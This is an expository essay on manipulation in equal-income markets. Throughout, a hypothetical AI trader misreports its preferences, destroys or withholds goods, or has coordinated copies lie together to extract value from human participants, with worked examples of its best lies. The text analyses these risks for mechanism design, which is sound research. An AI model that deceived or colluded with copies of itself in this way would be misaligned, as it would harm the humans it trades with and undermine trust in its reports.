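The economist Edgeworth described this problem in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), arguing that contract terms are indeterminate when competitors are few or when they combine, as workers do in a union. In a market with many independent buyers, competition narrows the possible terms. Two parties who each act as a unit have nobody else to trade with, so the outcome depends on which of them gives way.

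The AI would benefit from being able to commit first. If it can fix its report at the human's true ratio and make this known, no reply gives the human more than 6.5. But the human can punish the AI while losing very little. By reporting (3.1, 10) instead of (3, 10), the human appears to care more about good 1 than the AI does, and so receives all of it. The human's utility falls only from 6.5 to 6.45, while the AI's falls from 11.05 to less than 2. If the AI had stopped at (5, 15), the same kind of punishment would have lowered the human's utility by at least 0.33. The human loses less by retaliating when the AI takes more, so a cautious AI has some reason to settle for less than its best equilibrium.

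Adsul and colleagues consider a mediator who privately recommends a report to each side, possibly at random, such that neither gains by ignoring the advice. The mediator could help the parties settle on one equilibrium but could not make both better off than they are in it, because every equilibrium is already efficient. Adsul and colleagues conclude that buyers in Fisher markets will rarely report their true values, and expect reports that mix a buyer's own values with a guess at the other side's.

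Edgeworth thought that indeterminate contracts needed a principle of arbitration, and he proposed the greatest total utility. In the running example, this would select the honest division, with a total of 20, over either end of the range, with a total of 17.55. But honest reports don't always give the greatest total. Adsul and colleagues describe a market with three goods and budgets of 7 and 3 in which honest reports give a total of 15 and one of the manipulated equilibria gives 15.25. Edgeworth's principle also requires someone to compare the AI's utility with the human's, which the equal-income market was meant to avoid.

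If one side is known to be honest, the range of equilibrium outcomes narrows to a single point. Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, gives the example of Ann and Bob, who are dissolving a partnership. The company is worth $1.2 million to Ann and $1 million to Bob. A division is free of envy if Ann keeps the company and pays Bob between $0.5 million and $0.6 million. An arbitrator who wants the midpoint gives the company to whoever reports the higher value and sets the payment at a quarter of the sum of the two reports. If both are strategic, any payment in the range can be an equilibrium, setting aside details about ties. If Ann is honest, Bob claims a value just under hers, much as the AI copies the human's values, and she pays almost $0.6 million.

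*Sincere and sophisticated players in an equal-income market* (Velez, 2015) extends the analysis to equal-income markets for indivisible objects and money. Strategic participants again take advantage of honest ones and end up with the equal-income divisions they like best.

Whether honesty is a mistake depends on what the honest party could have expected from scheming. In Velez's earlier paper, a participant who expects the worst equilibrium loses nothing by committing to the truth, as long as someone else is strategic. Ann might have paid $0.6 million even if she had schemed. In the running example, an honest human facing a well-informed AI gets about 6.5, the lowest point of the human's equilibrium range. A scheming human might get as much as 11.05, but might also get 6.5, or only 3 if both sides copy each other.

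## What an honest participant keeps under manipulated prices

When the human in the running example reports honestly, the AI's best lie leaves the human with 6.5, which is what half of each good is worth to the human. No other lie could leave the human with less. In an equal-income market, every honest participant receives a bundle worth at least as much to them as an equal share of each good, and prefers no one else's bundle to their own, however many of the others misreport.

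### Two guarantees

Suppose Ann is one of N participants, each with a budget of 10. She reports her true preferences, and the others report whatever they like.

Ann envies nobody, by the same argument as in Varian's theorem. Every other participant's bundle costs at most 10 at the final prices, and the operator used her truthful report to give her the best bundle that 10 could buy.

Ann also does at least as well as she would under an equal split. At any clearing prices, the whole stock costs 10N, the sum of the budgets, so one Nth of every good costs 10. Ann could have bought that bundle, so the one she received is at least as good for her. A lie can raise some prices and lower others, but it can't change the cost of the whole stock, because it doesn't change the amount of money in the market.

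Neither proof assumes anything about what the other participants want or know, so both hold against an AI that can predict every report. Ties can't hurt Ann either, because her report is honest and any bundles that tie for best according to it are equally good for her, whichever one the operator picks. The lying AI in the running example could lose most of its utility in a tie, because its bundles were equally good only according to its false report.

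*Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (Segal-Halevi, 2017) proves a more general guarantee that holds for any group of participants and includes the previous two as special cases. When budgets are equal and goods are divisible, the bundles of any k participants cost at most 10k together, so one kth of their combined goods costs at most 10. Ann could have bought that share, so she likes her own bundle at least as much. A group of one gives the guarantee against envy, and a group of everyone gives the equal-split guarantee. If 50 of the participants are copies of one AI, Ann may envy their combined holdings, but she won't prefer the average of their 50 bundles to her own.

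Participants who misreport have no such protection, which is why the human and the AI could both end up with 3 by copying each other's values. But Brânzei and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium of the Fisher market, each participant gets at least 1/N of the utility they would get from the whole stock, a property called proportionality. Their proof covers all concave utilities and relies on the honest participant's floor, because anyone getting less than that share could report honestly and get at least that much.

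### How much an honest participant can lose

The floor is only the equal split, and a market is meant to do better than that. In the running example, honest trade would have raised the human from 6.5 to 10, but the AI's best lie took away that entire gain.

The same thing happens when participants need goods in fixed proportions. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two such buyers, one buyer's best lie leaves an honest opponent with the lowest utility that any clearing prices could give them. With equal incomes, this is the utility they would get from an equal split of the goods.

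Suppose an AI needs two units of processing for every unit of memory, a human needs the reverse, and there is one unit of each. If both are honest, each gets two-thirds of the good they need more of and one-third of the other. If we set each participant's utility from this outcome to 1, an equal split would give each 0.75. Under Chen and colleagues' formula for the best lie, the AI claims that it needs three units of processing for every two of memory. The price of processing then falls to zero, and both participants spend all their money on memory. The human gets half the memory and a quarter of the processing, for a utility of 0.75, while the AI's utility rises to 1.125.

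In a larger market, a single liar can't always push an honest participant down to the floor. Brânzei and colleagues show that with linear utilities, when one buyer changes their report, the price increases add up to at most that buyer's budget. Other buyers have no reason to move money to goods that have become more expensive from goods that haven't, so any extra money spent on the more expensive goods must come from the buyer who changed their report.

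This limits how much one liar can harm Ann. The bundle she would have received if everyone had been honest would have cost her 10. After one participant's lie it costs at most 20, so she can still afford half of it. A single manipulator can therefore take away at most half of an honest participant's utility, however many participants there are. If k participants misreport, by the same reasoning she keeps at least 1/(k + 1) of her original utility, which is little protection against a large bloc.

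### A lie that wastes goods

The AI's best lie in the running example harmed the human but wasted nothing. When both parties want some of each good, a lie can also destroy value.

Chen and colleagues give an example with Cobb-Douglas utilities, under which a buyer always spends a fixed fraction of their income on each good. The AI's utility is x^(1/4) · y^(3/4), where x and y are the amounts of goods 1 and 2, so it spends a quarter of its income on good 1 and three-quarters on good 2. The human's utility is x^(3/4) · y^(1/4), so the human does the reverse. There is one unit of each good, and each party has an income of 10. The AI lies by claiming to care equally about the two goods.

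| Division | Prices | AI's bundle | Human's bundle | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | none | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Market, both honest | 10, 10 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Market, AI lies | 12.5, 7.5 | 0.40, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.518 |

The AI's lie moves some of its spending to the human's favourite good, which raises the price of that good and lowers the price of the AI's own favourite. The human still does better than under an equal split but loses about three-quarters of the gain from trade.

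The division is wasteful because the human and the AI have different rates of substitution, meaning the amount of good 2 each would give up per unit of good 1 in a small trade. When both hold some of each good, an efficient division requires these rates to be equal, since otherwise both could gain by trading. The human's rate is 5/3, equal to the price ratio, because the human bought the best bundle at those prices. The AI's true rate is only 5/9, because it bought according to preferences it doesn't have.

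Any exchange rate between 5/9 and 5/3 would therefore suit both. If the AI gave the human a tenth of a unit of good 1 for a tenth of a unit of good 2, its utility would rise to 0.606 and the human's to 0.532. But no trade could restore the human's utility to 0.570 while the AI kept its gain, because the honest division was efficient.

The waste remains even when the AI chooses its best lie, which is to claim that it wants to spend five-twelfths of its income on good 1. This gives the AI 0.592 and the human 0.531. The AI buys less of its favourite good to keep the price down. The rates of substitution are then about 0.65 and 1.4, so some mutually beneficial trades never happen.

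### When everyone misreports

If everyone is strategic, no honest report constrains the prices. Like Cole and Tao, Brânzei and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the geometric mean of utilities under honest reports with its value in the worst Nash equilibrium.

With linear utilities, manipulation lowers the geometric mean of the participants' utilities by a factor of at most 2, whatever the number of participants or goods. In the running example, the equilibrium best for the AI gives utilities of 11.05 and 6.5. Their geometric mean is about 8.5, compared with 10 under honest reports, so it falls by a factor of 1.18.

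The proof uses the limit on price rises. In an equilibrium, no buyer can gain by switching to a report that targets the bundle they would receive if everyone were honest. The switch would raise the cost of that bundle by at most one budget. At the equilibrium prices, these bundles together make up the whole stock, so they cost one budget each on average. After the switch, a buyer's bundle would therefore cost at most two budgets on average. A buyer whose bundle would cost two budgets could afford half of it, so their equilibrium utility must already be at least half their honest utility. The ratio of honest to equilibrium utility is thus at most 2 on average, and so is the geometric mean of these ratios, since it can't exceed their average.

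Brânzei and colleagues also construct markets where the loss approaches a factor of 1.445, so the worst case lies between that and 2. About 37% of the participants in these markets are honest people who each want only one good, and no two of them want the same one. Most of the others each have a favourite good with almost no competition for it. By misreporting, they get all of that good for very little money and spend the rest of their money on goods that they barely value but the honest people want. Each honest person ends up with about 37% of a good they would otherwise have had to themselves, while the other participants lose almost nothing.

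One participant can lose a great deal even when the overall loss is small. If only one of about a thousand participants is in the honest person's position, the same construction leaves that person with about a thousandth of the good, but the geometric mean falls by less than 1%. The honest person envies nobody, because everyone else who bought some of the good has an equally small share.

For strict complements, the geometric mean can fall by a factor as large as the number of participants. In Brânzei and colleagues' example, each of N participants wants a different one of N goods. If everyone reports honestly, each receives all of the good they want. But if everyone claims to need all N goods in equal amounts, each receives 1/N of every good, and nobody can gain by being the only one to tell the truth.

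Suppose Ann tells the truth and bids only for her own good. The others claim to need her good in a fixed proportion to the rest, so their reported demand doesn't shift to other goods as hers becomes more expensive. The other goods are in surplus and become free. All the money goes to Ann's good, whose price rises to N budgets, so her one budget buys only 1/N of it. If the others had reported linear utilities, they would have moved to other goods as the price of hers rose, and her switch could have raised prices by only one budget.

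The loss can't be larger than this, because every participant in an equilibrium gets at least 1/N of the utility they would get from the whole stock. For strict complements, this equal-split floor may be the only protection left. Between the two extremes, the possible loss grows gradually as goods become harder to substitute.

These figures describe the worst equilibrium, which participants may not reach. In the example with N goods, honesty is also an equilibrium, since everyone already has all they want. Participants would suffer the full loss only if they settled into pointless lies. *The Fisher Market Game* (Brânzei, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proves that some equilibrium always exists for linear, Leontief and Cobb-Douglas utilities.

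### The conditions behind the guarantees

Ann's report has to be accurate as well as sincere, because people who report their tastes badly can lose a lot even when nobody manipulates the market. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) discusses Course Match, an approximate equal-income market that the Wharton School and other institutions use to allocate places on courses. In a laboratory test, students on average gave a value for only half of the 25 courses. About 16% of them would have preferred a different schedule from the one they received, and the median difference in utility was 13%. Soumalias and colleagues propose asking students to choose between pairs of schedules, so that a machine-learning model can correct their reports. In simulations, ten such questions raised the utility of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%.

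The equal-split guarantee also depends on exact clearing. If all the money is spent but a tenth of the stock by value remains unsold, the whole stock costs more than the combined budgets, and Ann can afford only 90% of an equal split. She still envies nobody, since she could have afforded any bundle that someone else bought. If the operator instead sells more of a good than exists, someone must go without part of what they chose, and both guarantees may fail for that person.

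An operator who can't find exact clearing prices can use an approximate method instead. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for dividing goods among participants with equal budgets and concave utilities. Measured by the utilities they report, each participant values anyone else's bundle at most slightly more than their own, and the geometric mean of utilities is at least about half its maximum. An honest participant therefore has almost no envy, whatever the others report.

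When two people with equal budgets want the same good and it can't be split, like the island's only boat in Dworkin's auction, no price clears the market. Segal-Halevi notes that making one budget slightly larger solves this, because a price between the two budgets then leaves only one buyer. But the person with the smaller budget will envy the winner.

*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) generalises this solution by using budgets that are unequal but as close together as the operator likes, and by letting the market clear only approximately. The clearing error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each course, has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of students. With 25 courses and at most five per student, the limit is about eight seats, according to the formula given by Soumalias and colleagues.

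The honest participant's guarantees are weaker in this version. Ann may envy someone, but removing one good from that person's bundle would end her envy. Her floor also drops from an equal split to the worst of N + 1 piles. These are the piles she would make if she divided the goods as evenly as she could by her own tastes. Segal-Halevi gives a short proof for markets that clear exactly. If Ann has at least 1/(N + 1) of all the money, she can afford the cheapest pile, which is at least as good as the worst one. The floor is low when goods are scarce, and with N goods or fewer it guarantees Ann nothing, because at least one pile is empty.

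The equal-split floor depends on the number of participants. One human facing one AI is guaranteed at least the equivalent of half of everything. If the AI enters the market as nine participants, each with a full budget, the human's floor drops to a tenth, though the human still won't envy any one of the nine.

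## How much a manipulator can gain

In the running example, the AI's best lie raises its utility from 10 to 11.05, or by about a tenth. In other markets, a liar can gain much more. The incentive ratio measures the worst case, which is the largest factor by which one participant can raise its utility by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed.

### The incentive ratio and its limits

Chen and colleagues define the ratio for a participant i with the true utility function uᵢ. Let xᵢ(uᵢ) be the bundle i receives after an honest report, and xᵢ(uᵢ′) the bundle i receives after reporting uᵢ′ instead. The incentive ratio is the upper limit of

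uᵢ(xᵢ(uᵢ′)) / uᵢ(xᵢ(uᵢ))

over all false reports and all the reports and budgets the others might have. Both bundles count at i's true values. If several divisions fit the prices, the definition assumes the one that suits the liar best. A ratio of 1 would mean that lying never helps.

| Preferences | Upper limit | Best lie in the earlier two-party examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, including linear | 2 | 1.105 |
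| Cobb-Douglas | e^(1/e), about 1.445 | 1.04 |
| Strict complements (Leontief) | 2 | 1.125 |
| Some piecewise-linear preferences | None | – |

Chen and colleagues show that the first three limits are tight, meaning that some markets come as close to them as one likes.

### Why a lie can at most double utility

Goods are substitutes for a buyer if a rise in the price of one never reduces the buyer's demand for another. Suppose this is true for every buyer, and an AI with an income of 10 lies. In their proof, Chen and colleagues consider what the bundle the AI gets by lying would have cost at the honest prices, which are the prices that would have cleared the market if the AI had told the truth.

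- Some of the bundle consists of goods whose prices the lie raised or left alone. The AI spent at most 10 on these, so they would have cost at most 10 at the honest prices.
- The rest consists of goods whose prices the lie lowered. Because the goods are substitutes, the other participants together spend at least as much on these as before, and each unit costs them less. They therefore leave the AI no more of these goods, valued at the honest prices, than it would have bought honestly. That part also comes to at most 10.

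The whole bundle would therefore have cost at most 20, or two incomes, so an honest AI could have afforded half of it. With concave utility, half a bundle is worth at least half as much as the whole, so the lie at most doubles the AI's utility.

In the running example, the AI's manipulated bundle would have cost 13.50 at the honest prices, 10 for good 1 and 3.50 for its share of good 2. Its utility rises by much less than 35% because it cares little about good 2. To nearly double its utility, a liar must already be spending its whole income on a good that nobody else wants, so that a lie can make that good almost free. It must also like some other goods nearly as much, so that the money it saves is worth spending on them.

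If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, as with linear preferences, Chen and colleagues lower the limit to 2 − s, where s is the liar's share of all the money. They explain that a buyer with a large budget already receives plenty and has less room to improve. The limit is 1.5 with two equal incomes and 1.999 with a thousand, so adding participants does not by itself make lying less rewarding.

### A thousand equal incomes

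*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that reaches this limit exactly. Suppose an AI and 999 humans each have an income of 10, and there is one unit of each of 1,000 goods. The AI values every good at 1, and so do the humans, except that they value good 1 at 0. If everyone is honest, every good costs 10, the AI buys good 1, and everyone has a utility of 1.

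Now the AI claims to have no use for good 1 either. The price of good 1 falls to zero, and all the money goes to the other 999 goods, whose prices rise from 10 to 10.01. The AI's income buys 0.999 units of these, and it also gets good 1 for free, so its utility is 1.999. Each human's utility falls from 1 to 0.999.

Huang and colleagues assume the operator gives the unwanted good to the AI. The AI can ensure this by claiming to value good 1 at a hundredth of the others. It then pays about 0.10 for good 1 and ends up with 1.989.

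Only the price of good 1 moves by more than about 0.1%. This is an instance of a price lemma by Brânzei and colleagues, who prove that under linear preferences, the price increases caused by one participant's misreport add up to at most that participant's income.

To see why, consider the goods whose prices rise, and suppose that Ben, whose report stays the same, buys one of them at the new prices. Ben must previously have spent his whole income on goods in this group. If he had bought a good outside the group, it must have given him at least as much value per unit of money as the one he buys now. The outside good's price has since fallen or stayed the same while the other's has risen, so the outside good would now be strictly better value and Ben would not buy the other. The same reasoning applies to every buyer of these goods except the liar, so any additional spending on them must come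 from the liar, who has only one income. Since every good sells out, the total price of these goods equals the total spending on them and can rise by at most one income.

The total amount of money doesn't change, so the total price decrease equals the total price increase. In Huang and colleagues' market, the price of good 1 falls by 10 and the prices of the other 999 goods rise by a total of 10, the most the lemma allows.

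With a thousand incomes of 10, prices total 10,000, so one lie can add at most 0.1% to that total. But the increase can fall on a single good. Suppose the AI likes goods 1 and 2 equally and wants nothing else, Ann wants only good 2, and the other 998 participants want neither. If everyone is honest, each good costs 10, the AI gets good 1, and Ann gets good 2. If the AI claims to want only good 2, its price doubles to 20 and Ann can afford only half of it. The AI gets the other half and all of good 1. The AI's utility rises by half, Ann's falls by half, and nobody else is affected.

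The lemma limits the amount of money by which a price can rise, not the percentage. A price of a hundred incomes can rise by at most 1%, while a price of one income can double.

### Why large markets only sometimes prevent this

Under the large-market theorems, the gains from manipulation vanish as a market grows, whereas in Huang and colleagues' market they increase slightly with every new participant. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues' market is large overall but not for every good. The AI makes only a thousandth of all purchases, so the market is large by Cole and Tao's measure, but the AI buys the entire supply of good 1.

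Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, prove that the most a buyer can gain by lying shrinks as its largest share of any good falls. They also show that lying can multiply a group's utility by at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's largest share of any good. The same limit applies to a single buyer.

Suppose Huang and colleagues' market is replicated so that it has k copies of each participant and k units of each good. Then k participants want good 1, and each chooses its report separately. If one of them pretends not to want good 1, the others still spend money on it and keep its price up. The liar now does best by understating its interest instead of hiding it completely.

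| Participants who want good 1 | Liar's honest share of good 1 | Gain from the best lie | Limit implied by 1/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | None |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |

Adding a single rival removes most of the gain here, and all of it in the running example. If that example has a second AI, a second human and a second unit of each good, the AI does best by reporting truthfully.

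An AI with ordinary tastes would therefore have little to gain in a large market, but one that wants something few others want could still gain a lot. A superintelligent AI might well want things that humans have no use for. Other AIs with the same tastes would compete with it for these things, as long as they decide independently.

### Other kinds of preferences

In Chen and colleagues' worst case for Cobb-Douglas preferences, the manipulator has a tiny share of the money. It truly wants to spend 1/e of its budget, about 37%, on good 1, which the rest of the market also wants, and the other 63% on good 2, which hardly anyone else wants. It gets nearly all of good 2 however little it spends there, so it claims to care almost only about good 1.

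The liar then spends e times as much on good 1 (about 2.72 times) and receives e times as much of it, because one small income barely affects the price of a good that everyone is buying. Good 1 has an exponent of 1/e in the liar's utility function, so the liar's utility rises by a factor of e^(1/e). If the exponent were some other fraction f, the same lie would raise utility by a factor of (1/f)^f, which is largest when f is 1/e.

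For strict complements, Chen and colleagues show that a manipulator can gain no more in any market than in the worst market with two buyers and two goods, and they work out the limit for that case. They also point out that lying is useless when every participant needs the same good most, relative to its supply. All the money then goes to that good, and the others are free. For example, when memory is the bottleneck for everybody's computing jobs, no participant can gain by misreporting.

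There is no such limit for some preferences that fit neither pattern. Chen and colleagues' example has one small buyer and one big one, but many identical small buyers can replace the big one. Suppose there is one unit of each of two goods, and an AI and 999 humans each have an income of 10. The AI values the goods equally. Each human values good 2 about 2,000 times as much as good 1 up to a certain amount, and values the two equally after that. Across all the humans, these amounts add up to 99.95% of good 2.

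If everyone is honest, each good costs 5,000, and the AI's income buys 0.2% of one of them. If the AI claims to value good 2 about 2,000 times as much as good 1, the price of good 2 rises to 9,995 and that of good 1 falls to 5. The humans spend all their money on the amounts of good 2 they urgently want and have none left for good 1. The AI buys the whole supply of good 1 for half its income, and its utility rises by a factor of 500.

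The price lemma fails here too, since the price of good 2 rises by almost 500 incomes. These humans buy less of good 1 when the price of good 2 rises, so the goods are not substitutes for them. People often cut back on other goods when a necessity gets more expensive, so the exception may matter in practice.

### Could a more capable participant achieve these gains?

Chen and colleagues take their limits as evidence that the incentive to lie in a Fisher market is fairly small. They argue that the extreme cases would rarely occur, and that a liar would have to know everyone else's preferences and budgets and correctly work out the best lie. They expect the effort this takes to keep rational people honest, though they acknowledge that not everyone will agree. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, also argue that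 misreporting takes effort, because the best lie is hard to compute and information about others is hard to get. Huang and colleagues add that people have ethical motives as well as selfish ones, and conclude that even a ratio of 2 leaves the incentive to manipulate "reasonably bounded".

Some of these results still hold when the liar is a superintelligent AI. The limits on the liar's gain already assume a liar who knows everything and calculates perfectly, so greater intelligence can't break them. How rare extreme cases are depends on what people want, not on how clever anyone is.

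The points about information and calculation are weaker, because they describe human limitations. A superintelligent AI could do the calculations easily and might also be good at predicting what others will report. Some very profitable lies need neither ability. The AI in Huang and colleagues' market only has to know that nobody else wants good 1. In the running example, the AI can get 11 of the possible 11.05 by reporting (5, 15), which requires only a rough idea of the human's values. And if only one participant can overcome these obstacles, the obstacles no longer keep the market honest, because that participant can still profit from lying.

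Chen and colleagues also simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, drawing values and budgets at random and trying 1,000 random lies in each market. The largest gain was 15%, and in some markets none of the lies helped. These results are only partly reassuring, because a capable liar would search for the best lie instead of guessing. Random tastes also make it unlikely that only one buyer wants a particular good, which is when lying helps most.

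A factor of 2 is not obviously small either. By the argument for substitutes, it corresponds to doubling the manipulator's income at the honest prices, and few people would call a market equal if it openly gave one participant twice the income of everyone else.

Ethical motives could also restrain an AI, if its developers managed to make it honest. The market would then depend on the AI's character, because the market's rules would still reward lying.

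### When the AI brings its own goods

All these limits assume fixed incomes. In an exchange economy, participants bring goods to the market, and their income is whatever those goods are worth at the final prices. So an AI that changes prices also changes its own income and everyone else's. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* shows that the ratio has no upper limit in this setting, whether preferences are linear, Cobb-Douglas or Leontief.

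The examples in its proof are somewhat artificial. In the Cobb-Douglas example, an AI owns all of good 1 and wants to spend half its income on each good. A human owns all of good 2 and wants to spend, say, 98% of their income on it. If the AI reports its preferences honestly, it gets half of good 1 and 2% of good 2, for a utility of 0.1. If it claims to want only good 1, the price of good 2 falls to zero, so the human has no income and the AI gets everything, for a utility of 1. But if it claims to want to spend 99% of its income on good 1, its utility is only 0.141. Almost the whole gain depends on the price of good 2 being exactly zero, because the human then counts as content with nothing.

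The Leontief example compares two equilibria that fit the same honest report, so the gain comes from luck, not lying. A small change turns it into a real manipulation. Suppose an AI and a human both need the two goods in equal amounts. The AI owns 100 units of good 1 and one unit of good 2, and the human owns one unit of good 1 and 99 of good 2. There are 101 units of good 1 and only 100 of good 2, so good 1 is in surplus and its price is zero. The AI's only income comes from its unit of good 2. It ends up with one usable unit of each good, and the human ends up with 99 of each.

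If the AI claims to need 2.5 units of good 1 for every unit of good 2, good 1 becomes scarce and good 2 becomes free. The AI now gets 100 units of good 1 and 40 of good 2, which multiplies its utility by 40. The human is left with one unit of each. With larger holdings in the same pattern, the factor grows without limit.

*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* shows that the ratio is again limited for Cobb-Douglas preferences if everyone owns at least a little of every good and at least one participant wants each good. With two goods, the ratio is then at most e^(1/e), the same limit as with fixed incomes. With m goods, it is at most m. In an example with three goods, where the liar owns 99% of one good and 1% of the other two, the ratio reaches about 1.50. These conditions do not limit the ratio for strict complements. The AI and the human in the Leontief example meet both conditions,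 since each owns some of both goods and wants both.

An owner can also manipulate the market without lying about preferences. If the AI in the Leontief example destroys two of its 100 units of good 1, the market has 99 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2. Good 1 is now scarce and good 2 is free, so the AI ends up with 98 units of each good instead of one of each.

Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg showed in 1974 that traders can gain by destroying goods they own, and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Manipulation via Endowments* (1979) that they can also gain by withholding goods and consuming them later. Postlewaite's result applies to every rule for exchanging goods, not only markets, that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they would be with their own goods.

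### Why pooling the goods helps

An equal-income market pools all the goods before anyone trades, so nobody has goods to withhold. A lie can still change what an income will buy, but it can't make one participant's income larger than another's. In the Leontief example, the AI and the human would each get 50 units of both goods. If the AI destroyed two units of good 1 before the pooling, it would get only 49.5.

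With linear preferences, a manipulator cannot gain by destroying goods before they are divided. Bei and colleagues cite a theorem that no participant is better off if part of the stock disappears and the same rule divides the rest.

When goods are strict complements, a manipulator can still gain by destroying some of them. Suppose again that an AI needs two units of processing for every unit of memory, that a human needs the reverse, and that there is one unit of each. If the AI destroys a fifth of the memory before the goods are pooled, both spend all their money on memory, and processing becomes free. The AI gets 0.4 units of memory, up from a third, and all the processing it can use. Its utility rises by a fifth, which is more than it could gain by lying, while the human's falls by two-fifths.

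Pooling also fails if participants hide goods and keep them. If the AI in the running example started with good 1 and withheld it, it would have all of good 1 and still receive half of good 2. Its utility would be 11.5, more than it could get by lying about its preferences, and the human's would be 5. Pooling therefore protects participants most reliably when nobody controls the goods before the division, as with unclaimed land.

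## Coordinated copies: how a participant becomes large on equal incomes

Pooling the goods stops participants from withholding what they own, and equal incomes stop any of them from outspending another. But the income limit applies to each participant separately, so a bloc of participants who choose their reports together has as many incomes as it has members.

### Four routes to size

A participant in an equal-income market can become large enough to move prices in four ways:

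- **Few participants.** Each of N participants has 1/N of the money, so one AI facing one human has half of it. Postlewaite and Roberts showed that the gain from manipulation vanishes as a market replicates, but only if every new participant acts alone.
- **Unusual tastes.** An AI with a thousandth of the money can still be the only buyer of a good that nobody else wants.
- **Copies with incomes.** If an operator gives every copy of an AI its own income, the AI's share of the money grows with each copy.
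- **One model bidding for many people.** In the DeepMind proposal for agent economies, every user receives the same amount of currency. If 600 of 1,000 users rely on the same model, it decides how to spend 60% of the money without owning any of it.

Copies of an AI, or participants that share a model, gain market power only if they coordinate. A hundred copies that each decide independently are a hundred small participants, no matter how similar they are.

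### Nine copies and one human

Suppose the AI in the running example enters the market as nine copies. Each copy values the goods at (10, 3), the human values them at (3, 10), and each of the ten participants has an income of 10. There is still one unit of each good.

The prices must add up to 100. If the copies spent all their money on good 1, it would cost 90 and good 2 only 10, and the copies would get better value from good 2. So they split their money between the goods until both are equally good value to them, at prices of about 76.9 and 23.1. The human spends 10 on good 2 and gets 43% of it, for a utility of 4.33. The copies get all of good 1 and the other 57% of good 2.

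A copy acting alone can't change these prices. If it claims to want only good 2, it spends its 10 there, and the other eight copies move the same amount of money to good 1 because they don't mind which good they buy. The copy gains nothing by lying.

If all nine copies falsely report values of (3, 10), there are no honest copies to offset the false reports. The two prices swap, so good 1 costs 23.1 and good 2 costs 76.9. The copies still get all of good 1 but pay less than a third as much for it, and they spend the savings on good 2. The human's 10 buys only 13% of good 2.

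| Division | Prices | Each copy | Nine copies together | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among ten | none | 1.30 | 11.70 | 1.30 |
| Market, all honest | 76.9, 23.1 | 1.30 | 11.70 | 4.33 |
| Market, nine copies report (3, 10) | 23.1, 76.9 | 1.40 | 12.61 | 1.30 |

As with a single AI, the exact limit depends on the operator breaking ties in the copies' favour. The copies can avoid the tie with almost no loss by reporting (3.1, 10).

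The human still envies no single copy. If the copies share their goods equally, each has a ninth of good 1 and about a tenth of good 2. The human values that bundle at 1.30, exactly as much as their own. The human values the copies' combined holdings at 11.70, but the envy test only compares individual participants.

### More copies, and copies that coordinate

The human's utility falls from 10 in the honest market with one AI to 1.30 in the manipulated market with nine copies. Part of this loss comes from the number of copies and part from their coordination.

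| AI copies | Human's utility, all honest | Human's utility, copies lie together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 4.33 | 1.30 |
| 99 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The last column also gives the equal-split floor, which falls with every new copy, whether or not anyone lies. The first three honest copies don't lower the human's actual utility, because they compete only with one another for good 1. From the fourth copy on, good 1 is so expensive that the copies also buy good 2, which lowers the human's utility.

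This first kind of loss involves no dishonesty. If each copy has a real claim to an income, the human is sharing a fixed stock with more claimants, as would happen if nine more people arrived. Someone who objects to this loss has to argue that nine copies should not receive nine incomes.

Coordination does a different kind of harm. In the honest market with nine copies, the human gets the whole benefit of trade. Each copy gets exactly what an equal split would give it, while the human gets more than three times that share. The copies have nearly all the money, so prices follow their tastes, and those prices happen to favor the human. When the copies lie together, they take the benefit and the human gets only the equal split.

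The copies' total rises by about 8%, while the human's utility falls by 70%. A limit proved by Chen and colleagues helps explain the difference: lying can multiply a buyer's utility by at most 2 − s, where s is the buyer's share of the money. If we treat the bloc as one buyer with nine-tenths of the money, lying can raise its total by at most 10%. For a bloc this large, even a gain that small may take most of what everyone else has.

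### How far a bloc can move prices

With linear preferences, one participant's lie can raise prices by at most one income in total. Brânzei and colleagues prove this only for a single buyer who changes their report. Their argument seems to extend to a bloc, although they don't state that result.

As in the single-buyer case, participants who keep their reports the same have no reason to move money to goods that have become more expensive. If k participants change their reports together, any additional spending on those goods therefore comes from those k participants, so the price increases total at most k incomes.

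In the nine-copy market, the limit is 90 and the price of good 2 rises by about 54. The bound implies that a rise that large requires at least six copies. In this market it takes seven, because with only six in the bloc, the three honest copies spend 30 on good 1 and keep its price above 23.1.

The limit on how much a bloc can raise prices need not become negligible as the market grows, unlike the limit for a single participant. If 300 of 1,000 participants coordinate, they could raise prices by up to 30% of all the money in the market, and so could 300,000 out of a million.

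### Large traders among many small ones

Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts found in 1980 that large traders keep their power over prices even when all the other traders are negligible. Earlier models had usually assumed which traders would act strategically and which would take prices as given. According to Busetto and colleagues, Okuno and colleagues wanted each trader's behaviour to follow from the trader's place in the market. They therefore let everyone act strategically and looked for Nash equilibria.

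Their model has only two goods, and no trader can both buy and sell the same one. Busetto and colleagues remove these restrictions by using a model of exchange proposed by Lloyd Shapley, in which traders can offer any good for any other. They also find that small traders behave as price-takers and large ones don't.

Scaling up the nine-copy example does not change the result. With 1,000 humans, 9,000 copies and 1,000 units of each good, every human's utility still falls from 4.33 to 1.30 if the copies report together.

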